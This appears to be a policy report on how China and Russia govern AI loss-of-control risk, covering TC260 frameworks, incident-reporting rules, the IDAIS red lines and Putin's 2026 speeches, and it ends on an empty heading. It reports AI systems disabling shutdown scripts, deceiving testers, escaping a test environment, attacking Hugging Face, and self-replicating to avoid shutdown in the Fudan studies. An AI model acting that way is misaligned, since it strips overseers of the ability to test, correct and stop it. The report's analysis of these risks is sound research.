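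None of this is law, but regulators can still measure companies against it, as Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he adds that companies that adopt the recommendations will find it easier to win users' trust. Chinese companies have a more pressing reason to comply, because they need the regulator's approval to offer many public AI services. A company waiting for approval is unlikely to ignore the regulator's preferred guidance, at least where officials can check. Officials have a much harder time checking how a laboratory tests an unreleased model.

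### What the Party leadership has asked for

In July 2024, two months before the first framework, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The call appeared in the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets the direction of economic reform. It is half a sentence long, in a paragraph on public safety, close to disaster response and biosafety. The decision covers generative AI separately, in a passage on culture and online content. Party drafters could therefore distinguish the danger of an accident from that of unwelcome speech, even though *anquan* covers both.

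Xi went further in April 2025, when he led a Politburo study session on AI. He said that the technology brings unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and he asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He came back to these systems in Shanghai in July 2026, where he also called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs in Beijing.)

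TC260 copied Xi's list of systems almost word for word into version 3.0 of its framework. Chinese officials normally repeat the leader's phrases to show loyalty and protect themselves. A speech by Xi, a framework that quotes it and a diplomat who quotes the framework are therefore little more than one piece of evidence about what the leadership believes. They are better evidence of which projects an ambitious official can safely propose.

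In October 2025, the Party adopted its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. It named AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capabilities, along with data, biology, nuclear technology and space. It also called for better laws, policies and ethical rules on AI, and for the spread of AI throughout the economy under the "AI+" programme. Ministries and provinces can easily measure adoption, so they will probably put more effort into it than into preventing a loss of control, which has not yet occurred in China.

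### Rules with legal force

In February 2025, China added AI safety to its national emergency response plan, which the central government uses to assign responsibilities in disasters. The revised plan mentions AI safety alongside threats such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives officials a basis for preparing, but the plan works through more specific plans, each with a lead agency, and it does not specify who would be in charge of an AI emergency. By contrast, China has had a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents since 2017, and the CAC coordinates the response.

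The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting algorithm research and the building of computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It does not require developers to test their models or keep a means of switching them off, but it gives ministries a firmer legal basis for imposing such requirements later. The amendments also raised the maximum fines for serious network security failures. A developer might face such a fine if its agent crippled critical infrastructure and the authorities found that the developer had neglected its duties as a network operator.

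The main 2026 text on AI agents is the policy that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued on 8 May. Under it, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, while users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final decision. News reports describe these as requirements, but *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the text a policy document that shows where regulation is going.

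The same lawyers say an agent's misconduct could still leave a company liable under existing rules on network security, data protection and contracts if the company gave the agent excessive permissions or kept no proper logs. It might also lose a dispute because it could not prove who had authorised an action. The May policy may matter most in such cases, since a court or regulator could treat it as a description of what a careful company does.

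### If a Chinese model escaped

The first rules to apply would probably be the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. They require network operators, which include almost any organisation running a system online, to report incidents above the lowest of four severity grades. An incident is an event that harms networks, data or the services that depend on them, and the cause may be an attack, a human mistake or a software fault. An escaped agent would fit this definition once it did enough damage.

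| What happens | Who would have to report under the 2025 measures |
|---|---|
| An agent disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The grid's operator, to its sector regulator and the police within one hour |
| An agent damages an ordinary company's network | The company, to the provincial office of the CAC within four hours |
| A model deceives its testers or leaves its test environment but damages nothing | Probably nobody |
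| An agent breaks into a server abroad | Unclear, because the damaged network is outside China |

The measures work well enough for an attack inside China. Reports of serious incidents would reach the CAC in Beijing within hours, and the CAC could order the operator to disconnect systems. But the reports would come mainly from victims, who may not know that the attacker is an AI agent. A developer who does know may have no damaged network of its own to report. Early warning, which Xi has called for since 2025, depends on the near misses in the third row. The fourth row matters most to other governments.

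Open release makes this harder. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards. If an altered copy escaped, the developer might learn of it from news reports. Chinese models have already shown some of the relevant behaviour. In August 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got past the limits of a test environment. Foreigners reported the incident in both available accounts, but the Straits Times places the test at Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke credits an American firm, Frontier Security.

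Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks only a major incident could change Beijing's view of open models. On the Trivium China Podcast, she also says China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would withhold information about what had happened. Her analogy is limited because an AI incident, unlike a virus, may leave logs that a foreign company can read. It is still relevant because a duty to report to the CAC does not include a duty to tell anyone else.

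### Tests before release

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The standard companies use for the assessment, which CSET translated, consists mostly of test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 from a bank and judge the model's answers, 90% of which must be acceptable. A separate test checks that the model declines questions it should decline.

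These tests measure how a chatbot answers questions, while the behaviour TC260 describes in version 3.0 appears when a model has tools, a goal and time to act. TC260 now warns that a model may behave better when it detects a test.

The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that does not reach the public. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal exercise. A Chinese laboratory could run the same exercise with an unreleased model without filing anything under these rules. The dangerous period might be over by the time the assessment came due.

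Chinese standards make outside testing optional. Developers may commission safety assessments from third parties, and the standards anticipate audits of open models by outside bodies and researchers, according to The Straits Times. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test frontier models in 2023. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions presented in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit there. It brings together universities, state research bodies and laboratories, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Some of the scientists involved also advise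 the government. In Chinese it is called a research "network", which is more accurate than "association".

Britain's institute is part of a government ministry and has its own staff and budget. It tests companies' models with their consent, sometimes before release. It differs from the Chinese body in who directs it, not in legal power. British ministers can instruct the institute to examine a model tonight and tell an allied government the result tomorrow, while the Association's members answer to different ministries, universities and local governments. The Association can represent China at conferences and compare research methods with foreign institutes, but nobody has given it the job of receiving incident reports or ordering a developer to stop.

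China has several groups competent to test models. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports, for example, that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A foreign government with an urgent question about a Chinese model could call these groups, but they would need permission from the CAC or the foreign ministry to answer.

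### Will the guidance become law?

Sceptics say that China's concern for AI safety is mainly concern for the Party's hold on information, and that its binding rules prove it. The rules support much of this argument. Whether a company must file its algorithm depends on the service's power to sway opinion, and a small chatbot can need approval that a far more capable internal model does not. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing worry about loss of control in version 2.0, but alongside an "unwavering focus" on information content. The catalogue in version 3.0 still includes threats to ideology and "cognitive warfare". The think tank that tested coding models accepts that very advanced AI could escape control, but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it thinks an escape is unlikely soon.

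In China, guidance often comes before law. In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 asked for rules on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, and by September 2025 a regulation and a mandatory national standard required such labels. Guidance also covered frontier risks early. The February 2024 requirements for generative AI already included a warning to companies about systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Sun Xiaobo said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Schaefer believes foreigners underestimate how much regulation Beijing is planning because they judge it by its rejection of American calls to slow down.

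But labels help censors as well as the public, which may be why they became law within a year. The same 2024 document also proposed registering models above a capability threshold, but that proposal had no similar backer in the government. The precedent therefore shows that China can turn guidance into law quickly when content regulators want it, but it is weaker evidence that China would do so for rules that serve only safety.

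Still, censorship does not explain the passage in version 3.0 on disabled shutdown scripts. It is more likely that the drafters, or the experts advising them, believe the danger is real but have not yet persuaded the rest of the government to accept the slower releases that dealing with it would mean for companies trying to catch up with American rivals. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that the Americans talk about.

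Binding rules will probably come first for AI agents, because regulators who want to know which software is acting for whom and engineers who fear losing control will both ask for identities, permissions and logs. China is drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world. If the standard covers only agents on sale, Chinese laboratories will still be free to test their most capable models without telling anyone.

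## Chinese scientists' red lines and their link to the state

Several scientists who advise the Chinese government have joined foreign colleagues in asking for stricter limits on AI than any in TC260's frameworks. They did so at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that has produced five joint statements since 2023. The Beijing statement sets out red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that developers must never let an AI system show.

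### Ditchley Park and Beijing

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

In the text reproduced in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI, the signatories wrote that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They asked governments to register all models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to agree on red lines. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it.

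They did not say what the red lines were. The second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, proposed five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create another of similar ability, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
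- Help with weapons: no system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The red line on weapons is about misuse, while the others deal mainly with loss of control. The line on deception protects the others, because tests reveal little about a system that can hide its abilities. Words such as "unduly" and "serious" are vague. For example, an agent that manages a company's advertising gains influence every time its budget grows, and someone would have to decide when that influence becomes undue. The signatories acknowledged that researchers still needed to turn the lines into tests.

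They were more specific about enforcement, proposing that governments register large training runs as well as models, and that developers prove their systems would not cross a red line. International auditors would check each country's rules, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the page does not name them. The meeting was private, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit anyone to the proposal.

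### Venice, Shanghai and London

In Venice in September 2024, the group turned to emergencies, and Gardels prints its recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wanted states to agree on preparations now, however long advanced AI takes to arrive. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that each state adopted at least model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", warning signs fixed in advance that trigger action. Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

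This is much closer to operational cooperation than anything the Chinese government has proposed, though it too lacks contact points and deadlines. Some of the same circle have kept working on the problem. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination that Concordia ran in Shanghai in July 2025 with two Tsinghua centres and partners from Oxford and Washington.

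The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai the same month, was about deception. The signatories claimed that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI points out that the earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the checking. They cited examples and case studies, which can show that a behaviour is possible but are a poor guide to how common it is in ordinary use.

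The most recent dialogue, in London in April 2026, shifted its focus from loss of control to misuse. Tsinghua AIR published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists predicted that criminals and terrorists with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked the United States and China in particular to coordinate against this and against biological misuse. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the "risks ahead".

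The change probably made the statement easier for governments to accept, because both Washington and Beijing fear such attackers and neither has to admit a failure of its own. But three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no terrorist or criminal involved.

### Who signed

The Chinese signatories include university deans, a retired diplomat and staff of a state institute. The table combines the organisers' page with the fuller lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

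| Signatory | Position | Statements signed, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor at Tsinghua, former president of the search company Baidu | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai; the lists disagree on Venice |
| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua, outside adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet) | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
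| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, member of a UN advisory body on AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Fu Ying | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Wei Kai and Hu Naying | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Shanghai |

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A few people from companies that the red lines would restrict have signed too, including Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research, who both signed in Beijing.

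The signatures do not commit the Chinese government, but they show that people who advise it hold these views and that it lets them say so abroad. In April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi warned of existential risks from AI at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in Washington chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026), Xue's institute, publicised the event. Chinese academics at state institutions generally need approval for such trips, so officials presumably did not object. But they had little reason to object, because American companies build the most capable models and a warning about such models in Washington puts pressure mainly on those companies.

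Access to officials at home is better evidence of influence. MIRI notes that Yao, Xue and Zeng all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Association is meant to advise the government, though its exact relationship with the government is unclear. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, said publicly that institutions had founded the Association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first time an official has confirmed that support.

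The scientists also have access to top Party leaders. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen spoke of "scientific innovation alongside safety governance". The official summary does not show whether they discussed loss of control, although Hinton spoke about it at length in public that week.

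### The Fudan self-replication studies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the first red line in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They gave two open models ordinary software tools, told each to replicate itself and left it to work without help. They counted a trial as successful if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The system based on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five trials out of ten, and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine. Neither system refused in any trial. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own models, which were more capable.

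In March 2025 the group extended the test to 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Success rose with size, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The researchers also saw a few cases in which a system copied itself to another machine without an explicit instruction, after learning during an unrelated task that people meant to shut it down.

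These results are weaker evidence of danger than the titles suggest. Five successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. In the main test the systems followed the researchers' instructions, which shows ability but not inclination. In the first study, the copy ran on the same machine as the original, so the system did not have to get past anyone's security.

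Later evaluations also distinguish between ability and inclination. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested agents in more realistic work settings and found that the risk of self-replication was widespread but depended heavily on context. Models that were equally good at copying themselves could pose very different risks. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published its own framework of warning lines and red lines with Concordia AI in July 2025. It evaluated 18 leading models and found that none had crossed a red line. The laboratory uses the term only for unacceptable outcomes and considers whether there is a plausible route to one, so it can accept Fudan's measurements and still disagree that a model has crossed a red line.

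The Beijing statement does not settle who is right. Its first red line forbids systems that are "able" to copy themselves without human approval and help. The Fudan models had no help, but they arguably had approval, because the researchers had asked for the copies. If the models crossed the line, nobody could apply the remedy the scientists proposed at Ditchley Park, because both are open.

The studies are still useful evidence about China. A Chinese university publicly reported that a leading Chinese company's model had crossed a red line more reliably than its American rival. Pan Xudong, who led the work, later signed the Shanghai statement alongside two CAICT officials. The Chinese government would have had good reason to discourage both the report and the signing if it regarded loss of control as a foreign scare story.

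### From the red lines to official texts

If scientists' views reach policy, their ideas should appear in official texts after the scientists propose them. Some do, but not all of those ideas came from the dialogues.

| Idea | Scientists | Closest official text | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching systems off | Oxford, October 2023: end every copy of a system that crosses a red line | UN speech, July 2023: people must be able to stop AI | Government |
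| Self-copying | Beijing, March 2024: forbid it | TC260's generative AI requirements, February 2024: warn of it | Government |
| Power seeking | Beijing, March 2024: forbid it | First TC260 framework, September 2024: warn of it | Scientists |
| Registering the most capable models | Oxford, October 2023: make it mandatory | First TC260 framework, September 2024: recommend it, without a threshold | Scientists |
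| Deceiving testers | Beijing, March 2024: forbid it | Third TC260 framework, September 2026: treat it as a defect | Scientists |
| International audits | Beijing, March 2024: make market access depend on them | None | Scientists |

Registration is the most persuasive match because registering models above a capability threshold is a specific policy, and TC260 recommended it within a year of the Ditchley meeting. Self-copying and power seeking were already common terms in international writing on AI risk, so the two groups could easily have picked them up separately.

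The influence also predates the dialogues. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms stating that people may halt an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control. China's UN speech of July 2023 and its Global AI Governance Initiative may both have taken some of their wording from that committee, so a scientist who appears to be repeating the government's language may have helped to write it.

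Official wording also resembles a warning from Zheng Nanning, a senior engineer who did not sign any of the first four dialogue statements. Zheng briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session on AI. Three months later, Concordia AI reports, he told the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". TC260 used almost the same words about self-improving AI in the preface to its 2026 framework. Zheng may have told the Politburo something similar, but neither he nor the Party has published what he said there.

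A less generous reading is that the state has borrowed the scientists' language without their red lines. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing dialogue, China issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had listed the same four qualities in the same order. The declaration includes none of the red lines that scientists had just presented to officials.

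CAICT's conduct supports this reading. Wei Kai and Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement, which calls for mandatory evaluations, at a dialogue that ended on 25 July 2025. The next day, CAICT led the release of a new version of the Chinese AI industry's safety commitments, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. The commitments are voluntary, and 22 companies have signed them. The new version adds a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining those risks, and drops earlier references to AI agents.

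The gap between the scientists and the state is clearest on open models. In London, the scientists wanted governments and developers to delay the release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities, especially open ones. In July 2026, Xi encouraged open-source release in the first of four points in his Shanghai speech, printed in People's Daily (2026). Chinese companies, which were often less alarmed than the scientists in 2026, rely on open models to win users abroad.

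The scientists have therefore had more influence on how officials describe the danger than on what companies may build. No Chinese rule yet sets a level of autonomy at which a developer must stop. Nearly two years after the Beijing statement, scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere were only starting a project in the same city to build consensus on guardrails (Zhang, 2026, *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing*).

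Chinese officials may share the scientists' fear but object to how they want the red lines enforced. Red lines would restrict the leading developers first, and most of those are American, so China could accept the lines themselves without giving up much. It would give up more by agreeing to register training runs and allow international audits. Foreigners can already download and test many Chinese models, but auditors would also learn how much computing power Chinese laboratories have obtained despite American export controls.

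## What Russia has said, and where it has been absent

Russia signed nothing at the first three AI summits, and it has published no counterpart to TC260's descriptions of models that resist shutdown. Its statements on loss of control come mostly from two speeches Putin gave in the autumn of 2026, neither of which has led to a binding rule.

### The summits

| Summit | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
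| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Absent | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Not among the signatories | Took part, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Not among the signatories | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | Endorsed the declaration |

Britain does not appear to have invited Russia to the summit at Bletchley Park. Britain was arming Ukraine, which Russia had invaded in February 2022, and Ukraine signed the summit's declaration. Sunak had justified inviting China by saying it was a leading AI power, and few people considered Russia one. South Korea and France, which hosted the next two summits, had both imposed sanctions on Russia.

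India did not exclude Russia, which is on the list of governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to Greater Kashmir. Russia also sent a delegation to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva and became a founding member of WAICO. It has therefore tended to take part where the host allowed it, and exclusion probably explains most of its absences.

This does not mean that Russia wanted to discuss loss of control. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* summarises it as a text about sharing benefits and respecting national sovereignty. Putin could also have talked about the danger at home without an invitation, but when he gave a speech on AI in Moscow three weeks after Bletchley, his warning was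 that the West must not have a monopoly. He complained that some Western search systems and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023).

### From "ruler of the world" to sovereign models

Putin's best-known remark on AI dates from September 2017, when he told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. He also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, that nobody should gain a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. Even so, foreign commentators usually quote the remark about ruling the world as a declaration of intent.

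Russia did not become a leader in AI. TRT World's *Russia announces AI alliance with BRICS, partners to challenge US dominance* reports that at the end of 2024 Russia ranked 31st of 83 countries in Tortoise Media's index and 29th of 36 in Stanford University's. Sanctions had cut off its supply of advanced chips. At that year's AI Journey conference, Putin still said that Russia must compete on equal terms in the race to create "strong" AI, the Russian term for systems with general abilities like a person's. Researchers most fear losing control of such systems, and a leader who shared that fear would at least have had reason to attach a condition to the race.

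Russia's national AI strategy dates from 2019, and Putin approved an amended version in February 2024. Its targets are about adoption, and TRT World lists three of its 2030 targets: AI should add 11.2 trillion roubles to national output, up from 0.2 trillion in 2023; 80% of workers should have AI skills, up from 5%; and yearly investment should grow sevenfold. The strategy also promotes "trusted" AI, meaning technology that meets security standards and harms neither people nor the interests of the state. This definition would exclude both a model that hides its abilities and an obedient model that gives unwelcome answers about the war in Ukraine.

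Officials have been clearer about the second problem. In June 2024, Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that models trained on Western data work in an ideological paradigm "alien to us", even when nobody interferes with them (RT, *Russia set to fight 'digital neocolonialism'*, 2024). In November 2025, Putin said that language models could sway the views of whole nations and called for a national task force on domestic ones (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025). The same day, he ruled out foreign technology in state governance, security and law enforcement (TASS, *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions*, 2025).

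By November 2026 Putin had partly retracted his 2017 claim that the leader in AI would rule the world. He told the AI Journey conference that people once believed this, but that having the latest generation of models no longer guarantees technological superiority. He may well believe that, though the view also suits Russia, which cannot buy enough chips to build such models.

### At the United Nations

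Russia at first questioned whether the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI. At the July 2023 briefing where China's ambassador asked for human control, the Russian deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, argued that experts needed to debate the subject first in specialised forums, which could take years.

One possible reason is that the Security Council deals with threats to peace and can impose sanctions or authorise force. A government that wanted to keep foreigners out of its computing centres would prefer to have AI classed as economic development. Fear of losing a vote is a less likely reason, because Russia has a veto in the Council.

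Russia's later conduct fits that preference. According to press accounts, it voted in February 2026 for the General Assembly's list of 40 experts to sit on the UN's scientific panel on AI, while the United States voted against. Russia also supported creating the Global Dialogue. In Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov says that only the UN can guarantee the sovereign equality of states and non-interference in their affairs, and that governments should not discuss AI in "closed formats".

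Alimov told the Dialogue in July 2026 that developers must obey the laws of every country where their systems run. He wanted trusted AI, open-source models and non-discriminatory access to computing power, and called on states to prevent "digital neocolonialism" (TASS, *Russia calls for joint efforts to counter digital neocolonialism*). He also offered other countries Russian scientists and energy to help them build sovereign AI (TASS, *Russia ready to share scientific, energy potential for AI development*).

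The principle of non-interference is hard to apply to an escaped AI agent. If an agent built in California were running on rented servers in Novosibirsk, the American developer might ask for the servers' logs or for the servers to be switched off within the hour. Russia's statements would allow an official to refuse on the ground that Alimov gave in Geneva, or to agree because the agent was breaking Russian law.

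In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). It excludes military uses, which Russia handles separately in its votes on weapons. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that the draft has 13 points, including one on respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Neither account mentions human control. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

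China, India and Brazil voted for Russia's resolution, according to Life.ru (2026). But it received only 79 votes, well under half of the UN's 193 members, whereas China's resolution on access to AI passed by consensus in 2024. The two texts ask for similar things. Part of the difference must be due to the sponsor, since many governments that will join China in a text on development are wary of joining Russia while the war in Ukraine lasts. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused Western states of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology.

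### BRICS and China

Russia has found it easier to cooperate on AI through BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. In December 2024 Putin announced an AI Alliance Network of national associations from BRICS members and other countries, including Serbia and Indonesia. TRT World reports that the network would support joint research on technology and regulation and help companies sell AI products in each other's markets. Sberbank presented the details. The network's members are industry bodies, which could compare methods of testing AI agents but have no authority to warn a government about one.

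Putin and Xi issued a joint statement in Beijing in May 2024, two days after the first US–China talks on AI. In the passage on AI, Russia welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, so it has at least endorsed a text that includes the phrase "human control". The two governments also agreed to consult regularly on AI and coordinate their positions in international bodies. This is the closest Russia has come to a standing arrangement with another government on the subject. The consultations would give officials on each side a contact, but the statement does not require either side to report incidents and concerns technological and diplomatic cooperation more than accidents.

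Russia's and China's interests also differ. At the Global Dialogue, Alimov complained that 90% of the world's AI capacity is in two states, and said that this makes equal cooperation very hard. News.ru (2026) identifies the two states as the United States and China. On that reading, his complaint applies to China too, although Beijing describes monopoly as a Western practice. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Putin offered foreign partners cooperation on AI if it preserved national sovereignty and protected data, according to Life.ru.

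### Putin's speeches in 2026

In Novosibirsk on 11 August, Putin asked a group of students and young scientists what threats AI might create. One of them told him that he had nothing to fear, and he replied with a smile that he had "never been afraid of anything", according to RT's Russian service (2026). He was joking, but several outlets reported that he was not afraid of threats from AI. Citing that headline as Russian policy reads too much into it. It is a little more informative that he raised the subject himself, four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The meeting also discussed the need to keep a check on how people use AI, according to the Russian broadcaster Channel Five (2026).

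Putin went much further on 1 October at the Valdai Club's yearly meeting of foreign-policy experts. He said that AI had already been seen making a decision by itself, "proceeding from its own understanding of expediency", in both civilian and military use. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, prints the remark without an example. He expected algorithms to take on more and more responsibility and said nobody could stop technical progress.

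Asked later in the session to say more, Putin said that AI should be a tool in human hands "at any rate, as of today", and that the final decision should certainly rest with a person, according to the state news agency Prime (2026). In Chinese texts, AI is *always* to remain under human control. Putin was speaking off the cuff and may have meant nothing by the difference, but his wording leaves open whether AI should remain a tool in human hands in the future.

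Putin illustrated the danger with the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov correctly suspected a fault. With AI in his place, Putin said, everything might have turned out differently (RTVI). The story is a good argument for keeping people in the chain of command. It is a weaker illustration of loss of control as researchers use the term, because the system made a mistake that Petrov was free to doubt, and it did not resist anyone. Petrov's job was also to report to his superiors, not to launch anything, so an AI in his place would have passed on a false alarm that others might still have caught.

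Much of the rest concerned the misuse of AI by people who control it. Putin warned of a "digital totalitarianism" in which someone tunes the algorithms to make everyone alike, and asked how states could protect their sovereignty without cutting themselves off from progress. According to RT's Russian service, he also said it would be very good to work out rules for AI in time, "in the interests of all humanity". He did not propose a body to write them, and in the same speech he criticised the UN as less collegial and democratic than its founders intended.

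His most specific comments came on 26 November at AI Journey, Sberbank's conference. He asked for limits on what AI agents may do without a human, then added that they were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were bypassing restrictions or trying to (TASS). This is the only passage in which a Russian leader describes the behaviour that TC260 had catalogued in September. It suggests that the government is worried about AI systems escaping control, not only about foreign spies or hostile propaganda.

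Putin was speaking in a commercial context, however. He said agents already sign contracts and make payments, forming an "agent economy" that needs legal norms. According to Kommersant (2026), he suggested liability insurance for developers and for services that use agents, and asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and Russia's AI Alliance to agree on rules and propose them to the government. Insurance could help, since an insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes will want the agent to have narrow permissions and good logs. That works for a wrong payment, but no insurer could cover a power grid failure across several regions, and a developer who could not pay for such damage has little reason to insure against it.

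The bodies he asked to write the rules also have an interest in keeping them light. The AI Alliance is an industry group in which Sberbank has a leading part. Four months earlier, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it had shown a platform on which agents from different companies negotiate directly with each other, under the slogan "controlled autonomy" (AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026)). Consulting its engineers makes sense because they know where agents go wrong, but leaving the first draft to them is riskier.

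Putin opposed "excessive bans" in another part of the speech, about people using AI to attack the state, infrastructure and business. He called October 2026 a "black October" because of the number of such attacks. According to Interfax (2026), he said Russia should build defences without trying to block the technology. He himself asked for limits on agents, but a developer who wanted to resist those limits could quote his remark about bans.

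Putin also said that employees and officials already use AI tools their organisations have not approved, and that building AI into working processes "can be irreversible". The Singapore Consensus describes a similar process, in which people can give control away passively. Once a factory has dismissed the staff who knew how to run it by hand, its managers cannot readily switch the AI system off, even if it obeys every command. Putin, however, concluded that bans would not work and that companies should reorganise around AI.

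### A proposal that AI should supervise AI

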